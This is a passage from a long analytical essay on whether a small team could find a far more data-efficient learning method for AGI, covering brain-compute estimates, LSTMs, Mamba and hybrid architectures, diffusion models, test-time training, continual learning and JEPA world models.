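Patel rounds this to ten. A comment under *Scaling hypothesis 2*, another forum post, compares the same saving with a gap of between a thousand and a million times. The formula comes from models far smaller than a brain, so it may not hold at that scale, but it would have to be badly wrong for size alone to explain the gap.

Developers have also had little reason to economise on data. Showing a model the same text four times works almost as well as using four times as much text, but new text has usually been cheaper. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns that followed hidden rules. The model then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, a bigger gain than ten times as many tokens of web text gave. But a factor of ten from size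 and a further factor of a few from reusing data fall far short of 50,000. The rest would have to come from what evolution supplied, which nobody has measured, or from a better way of learning.

### Less data can mean more computing power

For a small team, computing power matters more than data, and methods that need less data often need more computing power. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, trains on about two hours of play for each of 26 Atari games. Its average score is above the human baseline, although people still do better on many of the games that need long exploration. It learns a model of each game and trains on simulated play, so it has to compute many simulated moves for each real one.

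Byrnes accepts the distinction. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. He wrote that even if AlphaZero had needed the real rules for only 100 of those games and could have imagined the rest, he would still care about the 40 million.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that training an AGI would probably need at least 1,000 times more computing power than the best gaming graphics card can provide. Byrnes answered that he expects training to need little computing power mainly because of a direct guess about how much computing the brain does, not because of sample efficiency.

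### What a human lifetime of learning would cost

Byrnes guesses that AI as capable and as fast as a person would need about one gaming graphics card, for training as well as for use. He also says that the next paradigm will need 1,000 times less training compute than developers used for language models in 2022, by which he means GPT-4. A top gaming card performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Over a year, or 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, it would do

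10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 6,000 times what the card could do in a year. Byrnes's two figures therefore don't quite match, since a thousandth of GPT-4's training would take the card more than six years. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At 40% of their rated speed, that comes to about 10²² FLOP, or 1/2,000 of what GPT-4 took.

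One can check these figures against the brain by multiplying its computing speed by the time a person spends growing up, about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds for twenty years. The speed is the uncertain part. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second from what is known of the brain's mechanisms, and judged 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. A commenter under Byrnes's post estimated a whole lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

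| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Source | Twenty years of learning (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, low end | 6 × 10²¹ | 3,200 times less | 2 years |
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes, one gaming card | 6 × 10²² | 320 times less | 20 years |
| 5 × 10¹⁴ | Implied by the commenter | 3 × 10²³ | 70 times less | 95 years |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, central figure | 6 × 10²³ | 30 times less | 200 years |
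| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, high end | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3 times more | 20,000 years |

If the brain performs as few operations per second as Byrnes thinks, his gaming card would need twenty years to do the operations a brain does in twenty years of learning. He expects training to go at least 100 times faster than a childhood because machines can run faster, run many copies in parallel and avoid human inefficiencies. Speed and parallel copies shorten the wait, but only avoiding inefficiencies reduces the number of operations. To train in two weeks on ten H100s, the machine would have to learn with about a sixth of the brain's operations, which doesn't seem absurd, since children sleep for about a third of the time. To train in a year on one gaming card, it would have to learn with a twentieth.

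At Carlsmith's central figure, the gaming card looks far too slow, but a company wouldn't have to rely on one. The commenter reckoned that 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. A start-up or a well-funded university group could pay for that. Even at the top of the range, the computation is about an eighth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Unless the brain is faster than nearly all of these estimates, the largest developers have had enough hardware for some time but lacked the method.

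Each figure covers a single run by someone who already knows the design. Nobody has a good way to estimate how much computation it would take to find that design. Evolution's search took vastly more computation than any lifetime, and another commenter argued that forecasters should give weight to figures between those two amounts.

The estimates could also be too low because a neuron may do more than one simple operation at a time. Sutskever concedes that this could make things harder. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) found that imitating one detailed model of a cortical neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers. Byrnes answers that much of a neuron's behaviour may not matter to the computation. Engineers describe a transistor with 22 parameters, but in a digital circuit it only has to be on or off.

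Memory is a bigger problem for the gaming card. Storing 150 trillion synapses at four bits each would take 75 terabytes, more than 2,000 times the memory of a card with 32 gigabytes. The guess is right only if a well-designed machine can do without almost all of those synapses.

### Whether today's networks already work like the cortex

Researchers may already know the supposedly missing principle. One commenter under Byrnes's post cited Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in neuroscience, who has written that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Neurons can't run backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, in the usual way, so researchers might fail to recognise a familiar algorithm in its biological form. On this view, brains and language models do much the same thing, and the brain is just larger and has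 better data.

Byrnes concedes that the story is coherent but doesn't believe it. He says that cortical circuits look nothing like the layers of a transformer and that people keep learning all their lives. He also thinks people don't imitate as language models do. A model that sees many people say something in a certain context will start to say it in that context, whereas a person who doesn't understand it is more likely to ask what it means. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but a language model trained on no language would not.

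The same commenter also noted that several rival architectures, including Mamba and RWKV, roughly match the transformer without substantially beating it. This suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. But developers train them in much the same way on much the same text, so the bottleneck might lie in the training. These results are therefore weak evidence about a learner that works differently.

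### Why nobody has found it

One objection is that if a far better method existed, someone would have found it by now, because the discovery would be worth a fortune. Byrnes associates this objection with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and accepts that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. Byrnes's counterexamples include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier.

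Limited hardware partly explains why earlier decades didn't produce a far more efficient way of learning. Until recently, few researchers could afford even one training run on the scale of a human lifetime, let alone many, so those failures are weak evidence that no such method exists. The commenter who estimated the cost of such a run put the chance of AGI within ten years at around 20% even if current progress fizzles out. Byrnes's guess for the new paradigm was 5 to 25 years. The writer Yarrow Bouchard starts from the same gap between people and machines but concludes that AGI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Human learning shows that greater efficiency is possible, but that doesn't settle how soon machines could achieve it.

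Byrnes's main illustration in 2025 was the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. A $1 million prize and the promise of lasting fame hadn't produced a proof, but he saw this as no reason to think none existed. He imagined a critic saying that the hypothesis would have been proved if companies had spent billions of dollars on it, as they had on AI. He answered, "Maybe! But not necessarily."

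Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he doesn't yet fully understand. He released the proof as code in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. The software can't check that the statement proved is really the Riemann hypothesis, and the newspaper wrote that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming this. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), however, reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the next day. This is a specific claim about two bodies with the right expertise, so the proof is probably correct. The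 Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his confidence at 98 or 99%.

Byrnes's logic still holds, and in one respect looks stronger, because a proof did exist during all the years when nobody could find one. However, the way it was found counts against the small-team scenario. An employee of one of the largest AI companies found it using a model built on the current recipe. Byrnes expected language models to help find the next paradigm only as search engines and programming tools do, but Claude seems to have done much more than that here. If such models can also help find a new learning principle, the companies that own the best ones have an advantage.

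His further suggestion, that hard problems often have solutions that look elegant in hindsight, remains open. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. The code that Zvi reports is much shorter, but it is still not a simple idea that a person can state. A weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is a more encouraging precedent. AI proved that too, and human experts have since unpacked the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

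Mathematical proofs are also easier to check than new ways of learning. A model can produce thousands of bad proofs, and Lean can reject them with little compute. Testing a new way of learning requires training a system with it, perhaps a large one.

### Stronger models and learning from a few examples

Byrnes looked into how language models had become more efficient and wrote that he stood by his original post. In July 2026 he added a note that the models had a long run of small improvements largely because they rely on data and computing power, a reliance he doesn't expect a brain-like system to share.

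He also still thinks that LLMs owe most of their ability to imitating people, as he argues in his 2026 post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. In one commenter's summary of the argument, imitation teaches a model something with every token, whereas reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach anything new, and may mostly improve the model's sense of when to use strategies it already has.

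Byrnes wrote in 2025 that imitation has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. The Riemann proof doesn't refute him, since it may combine ideas that people already had. But it suggests that any ceiling is well above what any person has achieved, at least where software can check the answers.

Current models can learn some new things very quickly. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a leading model will often grasp a novel notation from one example, and it can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the manual once. The post also cites rising scores on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles in which the solver has to work out an abstract rule from a few examples, as a sign that the data models need for such puzzles is falling towards human levels. A commenter objected that even ARC-AGI rewards human visual habits, so it isn't a clean test of learning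 ability.

This kind of learning happens within the model's current context and doesn't change its parameters. Making a skill permanent takes further training, which uses the hundreds of experts and thousands of attempts. Patel thinks that developers may have made little progress in making training itself more efficient, and that models have improved mainly because their data has become broader and better.

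To compare people and learning algorithms fairly, Byrnes proposed giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience from videos, books and virtual worlds, then letting it practise driving for 30 hours. He argued that no existing algorithm would end up driving as well as a person, because otherwise somebody would already have built self-driving cars that way. The other side of the debate put a 60% chance on a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of real driving. If that means two years at the wheel, it is almost 600 times as much practice as 30 hours. They also granted that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, but expected them to need more computing power.

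## Architectures other than the transformer

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the transformer, and they usually train these the same way, to predict text. The results are therefore a good measure of how much a new architecture can improve a model without a new way of learning.

### What attention does and what it costs

A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token in a text. Most of its calculations handle one token at a time, and attention is the step that carries information between tokens. The model computes three lists for every token, called the query, the key and the value. It scores the current token's query against the key of every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the earlier tokens' values. In "Anna locked the door because she was leaving", the query for "she" should match the key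 for "Anna", so the model adds information about Anna to its numbers for "she".

In symbols,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of each query and key, and softmax turns scores into weights. With n tokens, QKᵀ contains n × n scores, each of which takes d multiplications. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the total computation as proportional to n²d + nD², where D is the width of the model. Doubling the length of the text doubles nD², the computation needed to produce the queries, keys and values, but quadruples n²d, the computation needed to compare and mix them. According to *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022), if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no exact method runs in time that grows substantially more slowly than n². A substantially faster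 method would therefore have to approximate attention or replace it.

A substitute for attention that needs less compute saves more as the text gets longer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts the operations in a standard transformer. By its formulas, the operations that depend on text length are n/(12D) times the rest, where n is the text length in tokens and D is the model's width. For a model of width 4,096, they are about 8% of the rest at 4,096 tokens and 20 times the rest at a million. The substitute therefore saves little when a developer trains on short passages, but a great deal when a model reads a long document or a coding agent works through a long history. Most of the compute in those long tasks goes to running a model that already exists.

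### From LSTMs to transformers

Recurrent networks avoid the n² cost. They read one token at a time and keep a fixed-size summary of everything so far, called the state. The LSTM, the usual design for language models before the transformer, works this way.

Byrnes cited curves from Kaplan's paper as a reason to set today's scaling laws aside. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text and compared networks with the same number of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did but fell behind on later ones, as one would expect if an LSTM's fixed-size state loses information when the text gets longer. But networks with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of computing power, so the comparison doesn't show how the two designs differ when given equal computing power.

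Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared LSTMs and transformers directly. They trained small networks of both kinds, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and measured how far the loss was above an assumed minimum of 1.9. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to bring this excess loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. At the amounts of computing power typical of 2017, the gap was about 77 times.

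A gap that widens like this means that the exponents differ. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their transformer, and the first two gaps then imply about 0.067 for the LSTM. With 100 times more computing power, the two networks would keep these shares of their remaining loss:

- transformer: 100^(−0.093) ≈ 0.65
- LSTM: 100^(−0.067) ≈ 0.73

The same increase in spending therefore removes 35% of the transformer's remaining loss and 27% of the LSTM's. By contrast, when Gundlach and colleagues removed several post-2017 refinements from a modern transformer, the exponent barely changed. All the refinements they tested were together worth less than a factor of ten.

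These experiments are good evidence that an architecture can change the relation between computing power and performance, though the size of the change is uncertain. Extending the curves to 2023 budgets gives a gap of about 350 times, but that is far outside the range tested. Few people have worked on scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap or change the curve. The transformer's advantage also grew with the computing power used, so it favors those who can spend the most over a small team.

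### State-space models

Mamba is the best-known recent attempt to make recurrent networks competitive again. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, built on state-space models, a family of recurrent networks that engineers can train efficiently on modern chips. The basic update is

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ  
yₜ = C·hₜ

Here xₜ is the current token's list of numbers, hₜ is the state after reading it, and yₜ is the output. A sets how much of the old state is kept, B sets how much of the new token goes in, and C sets how the state is turned into the output. In older state-space models these settings were the same for every token. Mamba calculates them from the current token, which Gu and Dao call selection.

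Suppose the state is a single number, and a text gives a door code, 7, followed by 100 words of small talk and then a question about the code. At the token "7", the network sets A near 0 and B near 1, so the state becomes about 7. During the small talk it sets B near 0, so almost nothing new is added. If A is 0.99 for those words, the state shrinks to 7 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.6 before the question. If A is 0.9999, the state is still about 6.9. A network that had to use the same A and B for every word would either add the small talk to the state or fail to store the code. Real states hold many such numbers, and the network learns during training how to set A and B for each.

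Mamba does the same amount of work for each new token however long the text is. Gu and Dao reported that it generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. Their model with 3 billion parameters also matched transformers with twice as many. Those transformers came from an older family of open models, and the comparison didn't show whether the same would hold for much larger networks.

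A model with a fixed-size state can fail when it has to look something up. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, gave small networks a list of random zeros and ones and asked for the entry at one position. The transformer was almost always right. A recurrent network got 83% right with 64 entries and 68% with 128, where guessing would get 50%. Training can't remove this problem entirely, because a state with room for a million bits can't hold a list of two million random bits. Attention avoids the problem by keeping everything, which takes more memory. In one configuration the paper describes, a text of about 32,000 tokens takes 128 megabytes per layer in a memory-saving form of attention and about 1 megabyte in a recurrent layer.

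Recurrence also has an advantage in keeping track of values that change. Merrill and colleagues tested the same networks on short programs that repeatedly swap the values of variables, with the task of giving one variable's final value. The recurrent network stayed near perfect as the number of swaps grew, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. In theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow an arbitrarily long series of swaps in one pass, again assuming a standard conjecture. Mamba has the same limit, and only some newer recurrent designs avoid it.

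Models built purely from such layers have stayed small. Those in three of the main families, Mamba, Hyena and RWKV, have fewer than 15 billion parameters, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). Most recent work instead combines recurrence with attention or improves how the network writes to its state. Test-time training, for example, turns the state into a small network that learns from the text as the model reads it.

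### Hybrids

A hybrid uses cheap recurrent layers for most of the network and keeps attention in a few, so that the model can still look up exact details. The cheap layers in many recent hybrids follow a delta rule. They treat the state as a table that links keys to values and write only the difference between what the table holds and what it should hold. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the version that the Chinese company Moonshot AI uses, called Kimi Delta Attention:

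rₜ = vₜ − Wₜ₋₁·Dₜ·kₜ  
Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁·Dₜ + βₜ·rₜ·kₜᵀ

W is the table, k and v are the new key and value, D fades old entries at different rates, and β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a program sets x to 3 and later to 7. When the 7 arrives, the layer looks up x, finds 3, and adds the difference, 4, to the entry, so a later lookup gives 7. A simpler layer that only added values would give 10. With many keys, the entries overlap and corrupt one another, which is why hybrid models keep some attention.

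Several large models now use this plan. The layer counts below come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) and, for Kimi K3, from *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka.

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Recurrent or linear layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H | Nvidia | 2025 | 56 billion | 54 | 10 |
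| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 48 billion | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 2026 | 397 billion | 45 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 |

Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are milder mixtures, in which many layers still use attention but only over a window of recent tokens. Other developers have kept the established design. *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, describes a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters that make only small changes to the standard transformer.

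The most careful comparison at matched computing power comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Merrill and colleagues trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters that was nearly identical to their earlier transformer, Olmo 3. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text after training on 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training on 49% fewer. Both models used about the same computing power per token, so the hybrid saved about the same percentages of computing power.

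They also fitted the Chinchilla study's formula to smaller models. The exponents for the hybrid and the transformer were statistically indistinguishable, but with the exponents fixed at 0.22 the constant B in the data term, B/D^0.22, was lower for the hybrid, at 83.7 against 94.9. If nothing else differed, the hybrid would need less data by a factor of

(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

This agrees with their projection that the saving grows from about 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. Unlike the move from LSTMs to transformers, the change seems to shift the curve without making it steeper. The shift itself is uncertain at larger budgets. For a run of 10²² FLOP, they project a loss 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the margin of error includes no improvement.

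The 7-billion-parameter comparison also used a weak baseline for long texts, because three quarters of Olmo 3's layers see only a window of recent tokens. After further training on long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 to Olmo 3's 70.9 at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. The Chinese company MiniMax found a similar gap between full attention and a windowed version. On one RULER task at 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the windowed version 72, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. These results are stronger evidence against windows than for hybrids over full attention.

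MiniMax's history is the best reason for caution about hybrids. Its M1 model of 2025 mixed full attention with a kind whose computation grows linearly with the length of the text. *MiniMax-M1* put the rental cost of the model's entire reinforcement learning at $534,700, for three weeks on 512 processors. The company then returned to full attention for M2, and MiniMax (2025) explained that efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it clearly beats full attention in a commercial system. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that in larger-scale tests, the company's linear and windowed variants were bad at connecting clues from different parts of a long text. One practical problem was that existing software couldn't always reuse the work a recurrent layer had done on text it had already read, which coding agents depend on because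 they reread the same files. For M3, MiniMax has since chosen sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the others.

Kimi K3 is evidence against part of that objection. At its release in July 2026, it scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. A hybrid can therefore come close to the best models at the largest scale. It is unclear how much of K3's quality comes from the hybrid design. According to hfviewer (2026), Moonshot says K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, K2, but that figure covers all the changes together, and no outside group has measured it.

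According to Raschka, most of K3's new components are meant to make the model cheaper to run. The savings don't necessarily reach customers, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot didn't price K3 as a discount alternative to its rivals. In November 2026 the company went further with K3.1 Pro, whose 24 attention layers each select at most 2,048 earlier positions per token, or about one in 500 in a text of a million tokens.

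### Diffusion language models

Transformers normally generate text one token at a time, from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with noise and improves the whole passage over several steps, though the network inside is often still a transformer. In the most common version, the noise consists of blanks, which the network learns to fill in by training on texts with a random share of their tokens hidden.

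Suppose someone asks a diffusion model where penguins live, and it has six blanks for its answer. On the first pass it predicts a word for every blank but keeps only the most probable predictions, perhaps "Penguins" and "live". On the second pass it uses those two words to help predict the rest, and keeps "in" and "south". On the third it fills the last two blanks, which gives "Penguins live mostly in the south". A left-to-right model would have needed six passes. Since every diffusion pass works on all the positions, the method mainly shortens the wait and may not reduce the total arithmetic at all.

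Diffusion models have needed much more computing power to train than left-to-right models. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) collects the earlier measurements. To reach the same likelihood as a left-to-right model, versions that use blanks needed 16 times the computing power, versions that start from random tokens 23 times, and versions that work with continuous numbers 20 times. The paper's own experiments lower the 16-fold figure substantially, so part of that gap came from poor training choices, but a smaller gap is still far from an advantage for diffusion.

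Diffusion models do better when text is scarce. In one study that the paper cites, a diffusion model eventually outperformed a left-to-right model when both trained repeatedly on the same data, probably because each repetition hides different words, giving the network a new exercise. This could matter if developers run short of text, but it would use more computing power to save data.

### How large the gains were, and who made them

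None of these alternatives has beaten the transformer by orders of magnitude. In the best controlled result, a hybrid needed about half as many training tokens, while diffusion models have mostly needed more compute to train. The larger savings are in the compute needed to run models on long texts. Some recurrent layers can in principle do things that a transformer can't do in one pass, but this has so far brought only modest gains on general benchmarks. The largest recorded advantage, 77 times at 2017 budgets, is the transformer's own. These results make it less likely that rearranging the network's layers would be enough for a small team to build AGI, though a model that learns in another way might still do far better.

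Small groups have a better record of finding such ideas. Two academics, at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, wrote the Mamba paper. But finding out how well such ideas worked in big models took far larger organisations, and the designs that succeeded at that scale are hybrids, which keep part of the transformer.

Large firms have been quick to adopt new architectures. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer in 2018, a year after Google published the design. By 2025, within about two years of the Mamba paper, Nvidia had trained a hybrid with Mamba layers at 56 billion parameters. Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet within about a year of its publication. Moonshot developed a closely related layer and scaled the models using it from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion between 2025 and July 2026. Rivals adopted Moonshot's layer just as quickly. GLM-5.3-Flash uses it, and so does the 80-billion-parameter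 model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), whose developers switched to it after tests on smaller models showed a loss about 0.02 lower than with Gated DeltaNet.

All of these ideas were public, so they were easy to copy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish little about the architecture of their best models, so they may have adopted similar designs earlier than outsiders know, or found better ones.

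## Other ways of learning

Mamba and the hybrids learn the same way transformers do, and after release their parameters stay fixed until the developer trains them again. Some researchers want to change how models learn, for example by letting a model adjust its parameters while it works, or by giving it something other than text to predict. If people learn from so little data because they use a better principle of learning, this research seems most likely to find it.

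### Learning while reading

Reading a document leaves a transformer's parameters unchanged. In test-time training, the model takes small training steps on the document as it goes, so that it compresses what it reads into its own weights (another name for parameters). Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a version on an almost standard transformer whose attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. The model predicts each token, measures its loss ℓ, and then changes its weights W so as to reduce that loss:

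Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η · ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

The gradient ∇ℓ is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step.

Suppose a novel has a character called Captain Zorn, and a single weight w sets the probability that "Zorn" follows "Captain", through the formula 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If w starts at −2, the probability is 12%. When the model first reads "Captain Zorn", the gradient is 0.12 − 1 = −0.88, so a step with η = 1 raises w to −1.12 and the probability to 25%. A second mention raises it to 41%. The name stays more likely even when the model's attention can no longer reach the pages that contained it. Real models spread such changes over many weights. One model with 760 million parameters changes 88 million of them as it reads.

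An ordinary pre-trained model gains little from these updates, because nothing in its training prepared it for them. Tandon and colleagues therefore also let the model update itself on each document during training, and adjusted its starting weights to lower the loss over the whole document. Training a model to start from weights that help it learn well is called meta-learning. The model makes one update per 1,000 tokens and changes only the last quarter of its layers. Beside each part that changes, it keeps a frozen part to preserve what it learned in pre-training.

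With 3 billion parameters and 164 billion tokens of training, the model predicted text better than a transformer with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it read the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind as the texts got longer. But the model was bad at recalling exact details. When a text of 128,000 tokens contained a hidden pass key, the transformer with full attention found it 99% of the time and the model 6%. On texts of 8,000 tokens, training also took 3.4 times as long as a transformer's, and developers do most of their pre-training on short texts like these.

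The updates last for one document only, so the method is closer to a better memory than to lasting learning.

### Learning that lasts

Providers usually update a released model centrally, every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). A model capable of continual learning would instead improve at a job by doing it, as a new employee does. The oldest obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys abilities the network already had. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes a way for models to learn from feedback on their work after release, cites a finding that larger language models forget more.

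Some of the forgetting has a simple cause. Each training step raises the score of the token that came next and slightly lowers the scores of all the others. If a developer trains an English model further on Korean text, training only lowers the scores of English words that never appear in that text. These changes would be tiny, but Adam, a standard training algorithm, rescales each weight's steps by the typical size of its recent gradients, which makes them full-sized. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces most of the damage in its tests to these absent tokens. A one-line change to the algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and the models learned the new material just as well. Repairing the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5%.

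The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) finds that the most reliable remedy is still to show the model some of its old training data again. Changing only a small share of the parameters also helps consistently. Reusing old data suits the model's original developers, since a group that builds on someone else's open model rarely has that data.

Preventing forgetting doesn't guarantee that a model can use what it learns. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3 models twenty facts one after another. Models trained on varied examples of a fact used it better in unfamiliar questions than models trained on the same statement repeatedly. Later updates often stopped a model from using an earlier fact, even though the fact still affected the model's output probabilities. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared approaches including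 better prompts, supervised training, reinforcement learning and compressed contexts on tasks that arrive in sequence. Reinforcement learning adapted best when facts changed, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward. No approach suited every kind of change, and a model can handle some kinds with outside help, such as written instructions, without changing its weights.

A model that learns from its surroundings will learn their mistakes, and the sensitivity to wrong rewards is one example of this. If "Zorn" was a misprint, the update above teaches the model the misprint. A malicious user could introduce such errors on purpose. Tandon and colleagues suggest training on a filtered or rephrased version of the text, but didn't try it.

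Even when a model learns correctly, the changes create a problem for companies that rely on it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning is the loss of certification, because every safety review, benchmark and integration test refers to one fixed set of weights. It proposes keeping the updates within a range that leaves the released file unchanged. Customers would probably still want new tests of a system that behaves differently from the one they approved.

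All of these methods start from a large pre-trained model and add to it. The published results mostly cover models of a few billion parameters, so they don't show whether a leading model could learn on the job for months without losing other abilities. If one could, the largest developers would have the strongest models to start from and the most users to learn from.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

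Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022 as an alternative to language models. A system that learns about the physical world by predicting every pixel of a video devotes much of its effort to details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA predicts a representation, a list of numbers that summarises the scene, and can omit such details. Researchers hope to use these predictions as a world model, which estimates what will happen next and what an action would change.

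Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested the idea at Meta on a larger scale than before. They hid patches of a video clip and trained a network to predict the representation of the hidden patches:

loss = ‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip, and Δ marks where the missing patches were. The encoder E turns video into representations, P is the predictor, and the double bars add up the absolute differences. If the network gave every video the same representation, its predictions would be perfect but useless. To prevent this, Ē is a slowly changing average of earlier versions of E, and training never adjusts Ē directly to make prediction easier.

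The encoder had up to 1 billion parameters and trained on more than 1 million hours of video. The researchers then froze it and trained a second network of 300 million parameters to predict how each movement of a robot arm would change the scene, using less than 62 hours of video from the arm.

To pick up a cup, the system starts with a photograph of the desired result and computes its representation. It samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts the representation each would lead to, and refines the most promising over ten rounds. The arm makes the movement that should bring the scene closest to the goal, and then the system plans again. Planning each action took 16 seconds on a gaming graphics card. A version built on Nvidia's Cosmos, which generates video, took 4 minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task.

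In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model trained on over a million recorded movements, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Each figure comes from only ten trials per laboratory, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is large. The system also needed a lot of help from the researchers, who gave it two intermediate photographs as well as the final one for each pick-and-place task, and tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Its predictions get worse the further ahead they go.

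V-JEPA 2 is decent evidence that predicting representations works for physical tasks, and it didn't need a frontier budget. Training the largest version the straightforward way would have taken an estimated 60 years on one of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Starting with short, low-resolution clips cut that 8.4-fold, to about seven years, or a month on 86 chips. V-JEPA 2 also improved with scale in the usual way. Its score for predicting the next action in cooking videos rose from 32.7 with 300 million parameters to 38.0 with 1 billion. The best earlier system, with 8 billion parameters, had scored 27.6.

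Some of its successors aim to simplify the training. *LeVJEPA* (2026) tries to do without the usual heuristics, and *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains the whole system directly from pixels. Others build robot controllers on top. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) trains a controller from scratch on a frozen encoder and describes rivals that attach the same kind of prediction to an existing vision-language model. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports evidence that these models are useful for choosing actions because they predict representations rather than reconstruct the image. It also notes that one extension, which represents uncertainty about the future, has been tried only on toy problems.

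LeCun presents the approach as a replacement for language models, but researchers often combine the two. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos, and got the best results at the time among systems with 8 billion parameters. No JEPA has yet shown language, mathematics or programming ability near that of a leading language model.

### Learning from experience

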